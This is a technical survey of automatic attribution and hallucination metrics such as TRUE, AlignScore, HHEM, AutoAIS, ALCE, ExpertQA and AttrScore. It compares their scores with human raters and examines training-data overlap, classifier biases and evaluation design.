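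Researchers were still using parts of TRUE in 2025 and 2026. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and QAGS-CNNDM with TRUE's labels. Each model agreed with 86% to 89% of the labels. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 disputed summaries from QAGS-CNNDM and 100 of the 242 from SummEval. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-CNNDM and 87% on SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-CNNDM rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

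This is weaker evidence than the relabelling by Nahum and colleagues, because the reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding and used their own ideas of what a hallucination is. However, some of the disputes may come from TRUE's conversion rule rather than careless raters. On SummEval, a single 4 from one expert is enough for TRUE to label a summary inconsistent. Both models accepted 29 of the disputed summaries with that label, and the reviewers accepted 21 of those.

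*Graphing the Truth* (2025) also evaluates a hallucination detector on SummEval and cites TRUE. It says 33.2% of the summaries are consistent, but TRUE lists that figure for FRANK, one row above SummEval, so this is probably a copying mistake. The mistake changes the baseline for judging accuracy, since a detector that labels every summary consistent would be right 82% of the time on SummEval, not 33%.

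### WeCheck, AlignScore and HHEM

Outside groups soon reported higher averages than Google's single metrics, using much smaller models. But their averages cover different sets of datasets, and all three metrics below had trained on data from at least one dataset in TRUE. TRUE mostly uses the development and test portions of its datasets, so the overlap may not involve the same examples. Still, a metric trained on a dataset has learned its style and labelling conventions, an advantage it won't have on new text.

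In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier about one twenty-fifth the size of the ANLI model, starting with ordinary NLI data. They then used three existing metrics to score texts, mostly real outputs of summarizers and dialogue systems. A statistical model estimated how reliable each metric was and combined the scores into a probability that each text was consistent. The classifier learned from these probabilities.

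WeCheck averaged 84.8 on nine datasets, 3.3 points above the ANLI model but below TRUE's ensemble. Wu and colleagues left out FEVER and VitaminC because they considered fact-checking outside their scope. FEVER would have been a compromised test anyway, since the NLI data included a version of it. They kept PAWS in the average even though they had trained on PAWS samples. That training made very little difference, since a version trained on summaries but not on PAWS averaged 84.6 and scored 89.2 on PAWS, compared with 89.6 for the full version.

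The overlap matters more for AlignScore, which Yuheng Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task, including fact-checking and paraphrase detection. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, finds the chunk that best supports each sentence of the text, and averages the sentence scores. In a 2024 Amazon study, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi ran AlignScore on TRUE again. It averaged 86.2 on all 11 datasets but 82.0 without PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC, on which it scored between 95 and 98. Following a suggestion by Zha and colleagues, they report the lower figure to show how AlignScore performs outside its training data.

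On the same eight datasets, the ANLI model averages 80.8 and WeCheck 84.2. AlignScore's lead over the ANLI model is therefore 3.1 points on all of TRUE but only 1.2 on the datasets that it had not trained on, where WeCheck beats it. (The 82.0 may be slightly too low, because Wang and colleagues omitted AlignScore's rules for cleaning up text, which lowered its scores on another benchmark.)

Wang and colleagues also found that AlignScore makes mistakes despite its good average. It gave 0.99 to a correct sentence about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise, and still gave it 0.97 after they misspelled her name as "Mari Louze". When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in another correct sentence, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They built a replacement in two versions, one with extra training on altered names and numbers and one without. The extra training raised the ROC AUC from 64.0 to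 84.8 on a test with altered names, but raised the average on TRUE only from 86.8 to 87.0, so TRUE barely measures this weakness.

The American search company Vectara released its Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) in 2023. Vectara's launch post, *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports average scores on TRUE of 87.2 for HHEM and 83.8 for AlignScore. According to the post, these averages cover nine datasets and exclude FEVER and VitaminC because HHEM's base model had trained on those two. But the model's documentation, *Cross-Encoder for Hallucination Detection*, gives the same HHEM score for TRUE without FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, and lists all three as training data.

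The launch post is probably right about which datasets the average covers. In Wang and colleagues' results, AlignScore averages 83.9 with PAWS and 82.0 without it, and Vectara's figure for AlignScore is much closer to 83.9. If the average includes PAWS, Vectara tested HHEM on a dataset used to train it. If HHEM did as well on PAWS as AlignScore did, its average on the other eight datasets would be about 86, which is still a good result.

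| Metric | Average on TRUE | Datasets left out | Overlap between training data and the datasets scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeCheck | 84.8 | FEVER, VitaminC | PAWS |
| AlignScore, all datasets | 86.2 | None | PAWS, FEVER, VitaminC |
| AlignScore, reduced set | 82.0 | PAWS, FEVER, VitaminC | None of these three |
| HHEM | 87.2 | FEVER, VitaminC, possibly PAWS | PAWS, unless Vectara left it out |

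Vectara used HHEM to rank language models by how often their summaries of about a thousand documents contained hallucinations. GPT-4 came first with 3.0% and GPT-3.5 second with 3.5%, a difference of about five summaries. A ROC AUC of 87 is not good evidence for such a ranking, because a judge with that score makes far more than five mistakes in a thousand. The ranking could still be right if the mistakes affect both models equally, but TRUE does not test that. Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* reports results for later versions of HHEM on two other benchmarks, RAGTruth and TofuEval.

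### TRUE scores and AIS raters

A high score on TRUE is good evidence that a metric usually ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones, especially if the metric was not trained on TRUE's datasets. It is much weaker evidence that its scores would match the verdicts of AIS raters. TRUE has no question-answering dataset, although answers to questions were a large part of the AIS study and are the usual output of RAG systems. TRUE and AIS also have conflicting standards for personal remarks.

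One reply in TRUE begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explains the word "philately". Honovich and colleagues argue that a metric should ignore the personal remark, and they count rejecting such a reply as a mistake. They found this mistake in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies they analysed. But AIS raters rejected the reply about Kentucky because of such remarks, so a metric that copied them would lose points on TRUE for replies like these.

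A later, larger version of BEGIN, which TRUE does not use, is closer to AIS, and two of the AIS researchers worked on it. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) had three raters label each of about 12,000 replies as fully attributable, not fully attributable or generic. They adopted the AIS definition of attribution but skipped the question about interpretability, and their instructions list personal stories and opinions as unsupported information.

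Automatic judges did badly on these labels. The best NLI-style classifier reached an F1 score of 46 out of 100 across the three categories. F1 combines how many items of a category a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. Individual raters matched the majority label with a precision of 96%. Part of the gap is due to the generic category, which TRUE merges into "inconsistent". Dziri and colleagues also used much smaller models than the ANLI model, so larger ones might have done better.

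They also found that the metrics relied heavily on copied wording. On average, unattributable replies that copied long phrases from the source scored higher than attributable replies that paraphrased it. This bias would distort comparisons between systems as well as individual verdicts, because a system that copies phrases but gets the facts wrong could outrank one that paraphrases accurately. The metrics also did worse on the two dialogue collections whose sources averaged more than 200 words than on the one whose sources averaged 27. Since all three contain dialogues, this supports the idea that source length itself is a problem, although the collections also differ in subject.

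## Replacing the raters with an entailment classifier: AutoAIS and ALCE

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) estimated AIS scores with an entailment classifier to avoid hiring raters at every step of development. They called the estimate auto-AIS. Bohnet and colleagues adopted the method, which they spelled AutoAIS, to compare question-answering systems. Both groups worked wholly or partly at Google. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University built ALCE, a public benchmark for answers with citations, around the same classifier.

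### Two questions, one classifier call

AutoAIS is easiest to follow in Attributed QA, where a system returns a short answer and one paragraph from Wikipedia. The classifier gets the paragraph as the premise and the question together with the answer as the hypothesis. It is a version of T5 trained to output 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise, and its score is the probability it gives to 1. For a question *x*, an answer *a* and a source *c*,

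$$\text{AutoAIS}(x, a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{entailment} \mid \text{premise } c,\ \text{hypothesis } x + a) \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A system's AutoAIS score is the average of these verdicts over all test questions.

One question asks for the order of the Marvel series on Netflix. The system answers with six titles, from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher*, and the paragraph it cites lists the same series with their years. The years establish most of the order, but *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* both started in 2015, and the paragraph doesn't state which came first. Five raters could easily disagree about whether the paragraph supports the answer. The classifier produces a single score, and the cut-off gives scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same verdict.

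The classifier call has no interpretability stage, so nothing separately checks whether the answer makes sense. This probably matters little in Attributed QA, because the answers are short and the question supplies the context, but it matters more for long answers full of pronouns.

Replacing the raters with a classifier also removes the majority vote. Four raters can outvote a careless fifth, but a classifier that misreads a certain kind of sentence will misread it in every answer, and running it five times would not correct the error.

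This classifier is a newer version of the ANLI model that averaged 81.5 in *TRUE*. Honovich and colleagues later gave it to the RARR team. It was trained on six datasets instead of ANLI: SNLI and MNLI, which contain general entailment examples; SciTail, which is based on science questions; and FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS, which are also part of the TRUE benchmark. Bohnet and colleagues list the same six datasets for their classifier, which Roee Aharoni, a co-author of both *TRUE* and Attributed QA, then released publicly.

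Because of that overlap, testing the released classifier on all of TRUE would partly test it on data similar to its training data. Evidence of the classifier's quality has to come from comparisons with human raters, since the 81.5 figure doesn't show whether it is good or bad.

### RARR's sentence-level score

RARR is a system that searches the web for evidence about a language model's text and edits the text to agree with what it finds. The text usually has several sentences, and the system presents up to five snippets of evidence. Under the original AIS rule, one unsupported detail would fail the whole text. Luyu Gao and colleagues instead had raters judge each sentence as attributable or not, and used the share of attributable sentences as the score.

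For the automatic version, let *y* be the text, *A* the set of snippets, and NLI(*e*, *s*) the classifier's probability that snippet *e* entails sentence *s*. Then

$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \underset{s \in y}{\text{avg}}\ \max_{e \in A}\ \text{NLI}(e, s)$$

Each sentence gets the score of its best snippet, and the text gets the average of its sentences. Suppose a text has two sentences and the system found two snippets. The first sentence scores 0.9 and 0.1 against them, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.2. The text scores 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. Raters who accept the first sentence and reject the second would give it 0.5, and the original AIS rule would give it 0.

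The formula has no cut-off, so even a sentence that the classifier labels unsupported adds something to the total. A sentence that needs two snippets together to support it will usually score badly. This is consistent with the instructions for RARR's raters, who had to find full support in at least one piece of evidence.

Many sentences are unclear out of context. For example, one of the texts introduces a British comedy series and continues, "It premiered on 24 February 2014 on BBC One." Before scoring, a separate T5 model rewrites such a sentence to include the missing name, much as the AIS definition replaces an answer with its explicature. This step doesn't penalize unclear sentences, whereas the human raters, who saw the text and the evidence side by side, had to mark a sentence as not attributed if they could not tell what it meant.

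Luyu Gao and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the automatic scores and 450 human labels, with some bias towards accepting sentences that humans had rejected. The bias is easy to see in their main results, which compare RARR with an earlier editing model called EFEC and with LaMDA's own search-and-revise steps. These are the scores after editing:

| Editing system | Factual answers: automatic / human | Reasoning: automatic / human | Dialogue: automatic / human |
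|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 64.3 / 48.3 | 58.6 / 51.7 | 47.4 / 48.7 |
| LaMDA | 49.9 / 30.4 | 43.2 / 27.0 | 36.2 / 27.1 |
| RARR | 54.9 / 43.4 | 45.1 / 31.5 | 29.4 / 28.3 |

The automatic score is higher than the human one in eight of the nine comparisons, by as much as 19.5 points. It still ranks the three systems in the same order as the human raters on factual answers and reasoning. On dialogue, the classifier scores LaMDA 6.8 points above RARR, while the human raters put RARR 1.2 points above LaMDA. With 150 texts and one rater for each, a gap of 1.2 points could be due to chance, but LaMDA's large lead under the classifier does not appear in the human ratings.

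Taking the maximum probably contributes to the bias, because an unsupported sentence counts as supported if the classifier mistakenly gives a high score to any one of up to five snippets.

### A thousand questions and seventeen systems

Bohnet and colleagues tested AutoAIS more thoroughly. They took 1,000 random questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and had five raters judge each system's answers. They published human and automatic scores for 17 systems, not counting the versions that used the classifier to select passages. Some systems searched for paragraphs before answering, some searched afterwards, and one generated the address of a Wikipedia page itself.

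The system-level correlation of 0.96 is far higher than the 0.45 for exact match, the traditional measure for short answers, but exact match is a weak baseline for predicting attribution because it ignores the source. It only checks whether the answer is the same string as a reference answer. It rejects "Julie Kavner" as the voice of Marge Simpson because the reference is "Julie Deborah Kavner", and it rejects 2018 as the year of Clemson University's latest national championship in American football because the reference is from before that win.

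A high correlation is also easier to get when the systems' scores are widely spread, and the human scores here run from 26.0% to 65.5%. But the spread doesn't fully explain the correlation, which is still about 0.89 among the ten systems with human scores between 46% and 52%.

The published averages show a bias that the correlation does not show. Six of the systems find their paragraphs with BM25, a search method based on matching words, and the classifier scored these systems 5.1 points lower on average than the raters did. Ten use GTR, a neural search method that compares texts by meaning, and their average difference was only 0.8 points. Each human score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, but the classifier scored all six BM25 systems lower than the raters did.

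Two of the systems give the same answers, which Google's language model PaLM wrote after being shown 64 example questions, and attach the top search result as the source. Switching the search method from BM25 to GTR raises the human score from 46.9% to 47.4%, well within the margin of error, but raises the AutoAIS score from 39.9% to 44.2%. A developer who had only the AutoAIS scores could wrongly conclude that GTR was clearly better at finding support.

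AutoAIS correlated much more weakly with human ratings on individual questions than on averages. Bohnet and colleagues therefore consider it fit for use during development only for average scores, and still take human ratings as the final measure.

### Letting the judge choose the source

Bohnet and colleagues also used the classifier inside two of the systems. These versions picked whichever of 50 paragraphs had the highest AutoAIS score, instead of relying on the search ranking. Human raters preferred the results, and attribution rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for the best system that searched first and from 55.6% to 59.0% for the best one that answered first.

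So the classifier is useful for choosing sources. However, human raters scored both versions lower than the trend among the other systems would predict from their AutoAIS scores. A system that searches for the paragraph the classifier scores highest finds good support, but it also finds paragraphs that the classifier mistakenly scores as good support.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that none of 50 paragraphs supports an answer and that the classifier wrongly accepts 2% of unsupported paragraphs. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is

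$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

An error rate of 2% for a fixed paragraph has become 64% for the selected one. The true figure would probably be lower, because the paragraphs are about similar things and real mistakes on them are not independent. Because of this increase, Bohnet and colleagues left AutoAIS scores for the reranked versions out of their results, and they ask other researchers to make the same distinction between using a metric as a component and using it as a test.

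### ALCE's citation recall and precision

Attributed QA allows one source per answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark for long answers in which each sentence can cite several passages. (Tianyu Gao is not the Luyu Gao of RARR.) ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The passages are 100 words long, and a statement can cite up to three of them.

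Tianyu Gao and colleagues link to Google's released TRUE classifier by its file name and describe their use of it as consistent with AIS. They wrote their own questions for a human study instead of using Google's rater instructions.

TheLABEL φ(*P*, *s*) is 1 if the classifier finds that the text *P* entails statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. ALCE joins all the passages that a statement cites into one premise. The statement's citation recall is 1 if it cites something and φ of the joined passages is 1, and 0 otherwise. Unlike RARR's rule, this lets a statement that draws on two passages pass even if neither supports it alone.

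Citation precision is meant to catch citations that contribute nothing. Let *C* be the set of passages that the statement cites. A passage *c* in *C* counts as irrelevant if it can't support the statement by itself and the other passages still can without it:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. ALCE averages recall over the statements in an answer and precision over the citations.

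One answer in ALCE's examples contains the statement "The US declared independence on July 2, 1776" and cites two passages. Suppose passage 1 gives this date and passage 2 only describes the debate in Congress. Together they support the statement, so recall is 1. Passage 1 supports the statement alone, so it is not irrelevant. Passage 2 is irrelevant because it doesn't support the statement alone, and passage 1 still supports the statement without it. Only one of the two citations counts as precise, so precision is 1/2.

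Other combinations give different results:

| Passage 1 alone | Passage 2 alone | Both together | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Does not | Support | 1 | 1/2 |
| Supports | Supports | Support | 1 | 1 |
| Does not | Does not | Support | 1 | 1 |
| Does not | Does not | Do not | 0 | 0 |
| Supports | Does not | Do not | 0 | 0 |

ALCE doesn't penalize an answer for citing two passages when either would be enough, because people often cite redundant sources for important claims. The odd result in the last row can occur if extra text causes the classifier to err or pushes the evidence past the classifier's length limit. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring smaller parts of sentences, describes a case in which the joined passages exceed that limit.

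Later studies often combine the two measures into citation F1, their harmonic mean, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does. The statement about independence would get

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

A high citation score doesn't make an answer useful. Tianyu Gao and colleagues returned the top search result as the answer, cited it, and scored 99.4% on both citation measures for ASQA. They therefore also measure correctness and fluency. Copying only the first two sentences of that result still gave citation scores of 98.7%, but those sentences contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

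For ELI5, the correctness score also uses the TRUE classifier. The system's answer becomes the premise, and the hypotheses are three claims that a language model extracted from a human-written answer. The classifier agreed with the researchers' own labels on 80% of 120 such pairs. Its errors therefore affect both the citation scores and the correctness score on this dataset.

### How ALCE compared with its human raters

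For the human study, Tianyu Gao and colleagues sampled 100 examples from ASQA and ELI5 and hired raters through the data-labelling company Surge AI. The raters judged answers from ChatGPT, the smaller open model Vicuna-13B, and a version of ChatGPT that wrote four answers and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall.

| Dataset and system | Recall: human | Recall: ALCE | Precision: human | Precision: ALCE |
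|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| ASQA, ChatGPT reranked | 79.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
| ASQA, Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT reranked | 59.7 | 63.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| ELI5, Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

The averages are very close, and the order of the systems is the same on both datasets. But three systems are very few for testing a ranking, and Vicuna-13B was so far behind that almost any reasonable judge would have put it last.

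As in Attributed QA, the reranked system is the exception. On ASQA, reranking improved recall by 8.6 points as measured by ALCE but by 4.6 points as measured by the raters. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Reranking helped on both datasets, but on ASQA the classifier's estimate of the gain was nearly double the raters' because the classifier was scoring outputs it had also selected.

On individual items, agreement was good for recall and weaker for precision:

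| | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against human labels | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Share of human-identified problems that ALCE found | 82.3% | 75.6% |
| Share of ALCE's flagged problems that humans confirmed | 84.2% | 66.1% |

In the last two rows, a problem is a statement with insufficient support (for recall) or an irrelevant citation (for precision). For every 100 statements that the raters found insufficiently supported, ALCE flagged 82, missed 18, and wrongly flagged about 15 others. These errors nearly cancel, so the average recall can be within a few points of the human figure even though the classifier misjudges about one statement in seven.

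The raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as imprecise. Tianyu Gao and colleagues attribute this disagreement to partial support. The raters could choose "fully supports", "partially supports" or "does not support", and a partly supporting citation counted as precise if the statement had full support overall. The classifier has only two outputs, so it cannot record partial support. If a statement cites three passages and one of them confirms a detail that the other two also cover, ALCE marks that passage as irrelevant, although a reader might find it helpful.

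*ALiiCE* gives a similar example. A sentence makes two claims, and one source supports both while another supports only the second. ALCE counts the second source as redundant even though the writer placed it reasonably. Tianyu Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to recognize partial support, but it did poorly. (That was in 2023, and current models would probably do better.)

Part of this disagreement comes from the definition, so a perfect entailment classifier would not remove it. The classifier would correctly classify the extra passage as not entailing the whole statement and the others as entailing it. The formula would then mark the extra passage's citation as irrelevant, which contradicts the raters' judgment.

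### Where domain experts saw more support

ALCE's raters judged fairly general questions. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) asked people with training and at least three years of work experience in their fields to write their own questions and then judge the answers sentence by sentence. For each claim, the experts decided whether the evidence fully supported it. The dataset has 2,177 questions from 32 fields, including medicine, law and engineering.

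Malaviya and colleagues ran the TRUE classifier on the same claims. Precision here is the share of the classifier's acceptances that the experts confirmed, and recall is the share of the expert-supported claims that it accepted. (These are ordinary measures of a classifier, unrelated to ALCE's citation precision and recall.)

| System that wrote the answers | Precision | Recall | Recall after fine-tuning |
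|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Google search first | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4, search of the Sphere web collection first | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, Sphere search afterwards | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, Google search afterwards | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 without search | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

When the classifier accepted a claim, the experts usually agreed. But it rejected 62% of the claims they judged fully supported, giving an F1 of only 0.53.

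The differences between systems are more worrying for a benchmark, because they can make equally good systems look very different. Suppose experts find full support for 60 of 100 claims from GPT-4, whether it searches Google before or after writing. At the recall rates in the table, the classifier would accept about 44 of those 60 if GPT-4 searched first and 10 if it searched afterwards. Attributed QA shows a milder version of this pattern, where the classifier gave lower scores than the raters to all eight systems that answered first and searched afterwards.

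Some of the disagreement comes from the experts' background knowledge. One claim recommends baking soda or calcium carbonate to raise the pH of water. The source says that alkalis raise pH and names baking soda, but doesn't mention calcium carbonate. The expert accepted the claim, presumably because a chemist knows that calcium carbonate is an alkali. The classifier rejected it, as the AIS rule against outside assumptions arguably requires. It is fair to count this as the classifier's mistake only if the goal is to predict experts' judgments.

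In another case, the classifier's setup seems to be at fault. A claim about signs of fetal death on an X-ray cites one source for gas in the fetus and another for a sign called Deuel's halo. The expert combined the sources, but the classifier did not find full support. ExpertQA paired claims with pieces of evidence, and if the evidence was longer than 512 tokens, it kept only the two sentences with the highest entailment scores. A claim that depends on three sentences is then unlikely to be classified as fully supported. Joining the cited passages, as ALCE does, would probably have led the classifier to find support for some of these claims, so the recall of 0.38 applies to the classifier as ExpertQA ran it.

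Fine-tuning on ExpertQA's own labels raised recall to 0.91 and F1 to 0.86, while precision fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The model could evidently learn most of the experts' standard, which also means its original standard was different. Anyone who uses the released version without such fine-tuning is still applying the original standard.

RARR's scores were too high and ExpertQA's were too low, although both papers used a TRUE classifier trained on the same six datasets. The direction of the classifier's bias depends on the texts and on how the evaluator combines the evidence, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct it.

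### The classifier after 2023

Stolfo (2024), in *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation*, used the classifier to check sentences against both the retrieved documents and documents from the language models' training data. He called the result groundedness, although it is attribution to particular documents.

Even for Falcon 180B, the largest model in the study, the classifier found no support in either place for about a quarter of the output that contained correct answers. Stolfo had annotators check 100 cases, and they agreed with the classifier in 82% of them. For unsupported sentences from correct answers, agreement was 98%. This is much better than the ExpertQA result would suggest, but the annotators saw the classifier's label and only had to decide whether it was right. People tend to go along with an answer they are shown, so annotators working independently might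 have agreed with the classifier less often.

*FineRef* (2026), which trains language models to correct their own citations, still uses the classifier to report ALCE's citation F1. It lists 73.1 for ChatGPT and 71.9 for GPT-4 on ASQA, both within 0.1 of the F1 scores implied by the recall and precision that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023. Keeping the same classifier lets researchers compare a new method with those models on the same scale, but it also preserves the classifier's errors. A method could score higher by writing sentences closer to the source's wording without giving readers better support.

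*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests what happens to citations when software shortens the retrieved passages. Its main judge is the entailment model DeBERTa. The researchers also ran the TRUE classifier on 800 saved answers with 1,627 claims to see how much the results depended on the judge. The classifier scored 6,015 pairs of texts in 419 seconds, about 14 a second. The two judges had different limits on text length, so a difference between their scores could come from missing text as well as from the models themselves.

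Instructions for an LLM judge can cover cases such as partial support, which a yes-or-no classifier cannot express, but the judge's verdicts may still differ from human ones. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.83) far more than with human labels (about 0.47).

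## AttrScore: three labels and a language model as judge

The TRUE classifier gives an unsupported answer the same label whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention the matter. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues at Ohio State University, 2023) introduced AttrScore, which distinguishes the two cases. The researchers built judges by prompting large language models and by fine-tuning smaller ones, then tested both on answers from a real search engine.

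### One reference and three labels

An AttrScore judge receives a user's question *q*, the system's answer *a* and one cited reference *x*. It has to complete the sentence "according to *x*, the answer *a* to the query *q* is" with one of three labels:

- *attributable*, if the reference fully supports the answer
- *extrapolatory*, if the reference doesn't contain enough information to confirm it
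- *contradictory*, if the answer conflicts with the reference

In one example, the answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31%, but the reference gives 3.81%, so the answer is contradictory. Another answer gives the highest average petrol price in the US as $6.34 a gallon, in California. The reference has only the national average, so this answer is extrapolatory.

Yue and colleagues cite AIS, and their definition also requires full support from a given source and uses an "according to" test. They left out the generic hearer, the flag for unusable items and the interpretability stage. Their annotators saw the question, answer and reference together, so they could have used the reference to interpret an unclear answer.

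If a sentence cites two pages, AttrScore treats each page as a separate case. A statement that needs both pages then fails twice, although ALCE, which joins the cited passages, could accept it. Yue and colleagues regard the single reference as a basic unit from which evaluators can build harder cases. But an evaluator can't tell from two "extrapolatory" verdicts whether the pages together would support the statement.

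The extra label could help someone repair a system. Many contradictory answers suggest that the model misreads its sources, while many extrapolatory ones suggest that it searches badly or adds things from memory. An evaluator who wants a yes-or-no score like AIS's can merge the two error labels.

The boundary between those labels is not always clear. One answer gives the length of Norway's coastline as 100,915 km, including fjords and islands, while the reference gives "a low-resolution coastline of over 25,000 kilometers". The annotators labeled this "contradictory", but measuring a jagged coast more finely gives a longer result, so both figures can be right, and "extrapolatory" seems at least as good a label.

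### Making errors by swapping answers

Labelled attribution errors were scarce and expensive to collect, so the Ohio State group trained its smaller models on about 64,000 examples from other tasks: 20,000 each from question answering, fact-checking and NLI, and 3,800 from summarization.

Most fact-checking and NLI datasets already had suitable labels. "Supports" and "entailment" became attributable, "refutes" and "contradiction" became contradictory, and "not enough information" and "neutral" became extrapolatory.

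Question-answering datasets supply correct answers, so the researchers had to create the errors themselves. One question asks which apostle had a thorn in his side. The answer is Paul, and the accompanying passage traces the phrase to one of his letters. From this example they could make several wrong ones:

- Change the answer to Phillip and label it contradictory.
- Keep Paul in the answer, but change the passage so that it names the apostle John. This is also contradictory.
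- Keep the answer and replace the passage with one about "thorn", a letter of the Old English alphabet. The answer is now extrapolatory.

Flan-T5, Google's instruction-following version of T5, produced the substitute answers, and a BM25 search found passages without the correct answer. ChatGPT then expanded the short answers into full sentences, because search engines usually answer in sentences.

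Many of these errors are cruder than real ones. A passage about the alphabet is easy to reject, but the petrol passage is on the right subject and lacks only the figure for California. Some of the labels are also doubtful. A passage about Paul's thorn does not rule out that Phillip had one too, so a careful judge could call the Phillip answer extrapolatory.

Some of the summarization labels depend on whether a detail is true, when they should depend only on the source. In a dataset called XENT, the researchers labelled invented details as extrapolatory if they were true and contradictory if they were false, even when the source mentioned neither. They also labelled human-written reference summaries from two datasets as attributable by default, although AIS raters had rejected many summaries of this kind. Summarization supplied only about 6% of the training examples, so these problems probably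 had a limited effect.

AttrScore's training data draw on five of the six datasets used to train the TRUE classifier, all but PAWS. Its Flan-T5 judges also belong to the same model family as that classifier, so they are not independent of it.

### Results on simulated and real answers

The first test set, AttrEval-Simulation, contains 4,000 examples that the researchers made in the same way from six other question-answering datasets. They checked 50 at random and found that 84% had the right label. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. If it is 84%, a perfect judge would score only 84%.

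AttrEval-GenSearch contains 242 examples from New Bing, a version of Microsoft's search engine that writes answers and cites web pages. The researchers wrote new questions in 12 subject areas and tried to include facts from after 2021. They took the first sentence that answered each question and labelled it against the page it cited. (Their printed guidelines swap the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", but the worked examples below them are correct, so this is probably only a printing mistake.)

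The table gives F1 scores for each label. The overall score is the percentage of correct labels. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no worked examples, and "few-shot" means it contained three.

| Judge | New Bing: attributable | New Bing: contradictory | New Bing: extrapolatory | New Bing: overall | Simulated: contradictory | Simulated: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 87.3 | 45.0 | 89.6 | 85.1 | 23.2 | 55.6 |
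| GPT-4, few-shot | 85.2 | 53.3 | 88.9 | 84.3 | 31.3 | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 61.2 | 20.6 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 17.9 | 43.2 |
| Flan-T5 3B, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 44.4 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 48.7 | 55.7 |
| Flan-T5 11B, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 38.9 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 55.4 |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned | 69.4 | 37.7 | 79.9 | 72.1 | 49.1 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 47.2 | 25.2 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 65.0 |

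GPT-4 was clearly the best judge of the New Bing answers, but it was poor at recognizing contradictions, which it mostly accepted as attributable. This had little effect on its overall score of 85.1 because contradictions were rare. The overall score is an average of the F1 scores for the three labels (87.3, 45.0 for contradictions, and 89.6), weighted by how often each label occurs in the human labels and the judge's verdicts combined. To produce that average, contradictions must have a weight of between 5% and 10%, or about 13 to 24 answers. With so few answers, the contradiction score could easily change by several points in another sample.

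Only about a third of the New Bing answers were attributable, judging by the results of Alpaca 7B, a small open model that evidently labeled nearly everything attributable and was right 34.3% of the time. If contradictions were as rare as GPT-4's scores suggest, more than half of the answers were extrapolatory, and a judge that always gave that label would have done about as well as ChatGPT.

The simulated test produced a very different ranking. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, beat GPT-4 there by more than nine points, although the researchers ran GPT-4 on only 500 of the simulated examples. RoBERTa got only half of the New Bing answers right, probably because the fine-tuned models had learned the patterns that answer-swapping leaves behind. GPT-4 had no such training and may also have lost points on the simulated test for reasonably disagreeing with labels like the one for Phillip.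 The New Bing results are therefore the better guide to real use, despite the smaller sample.

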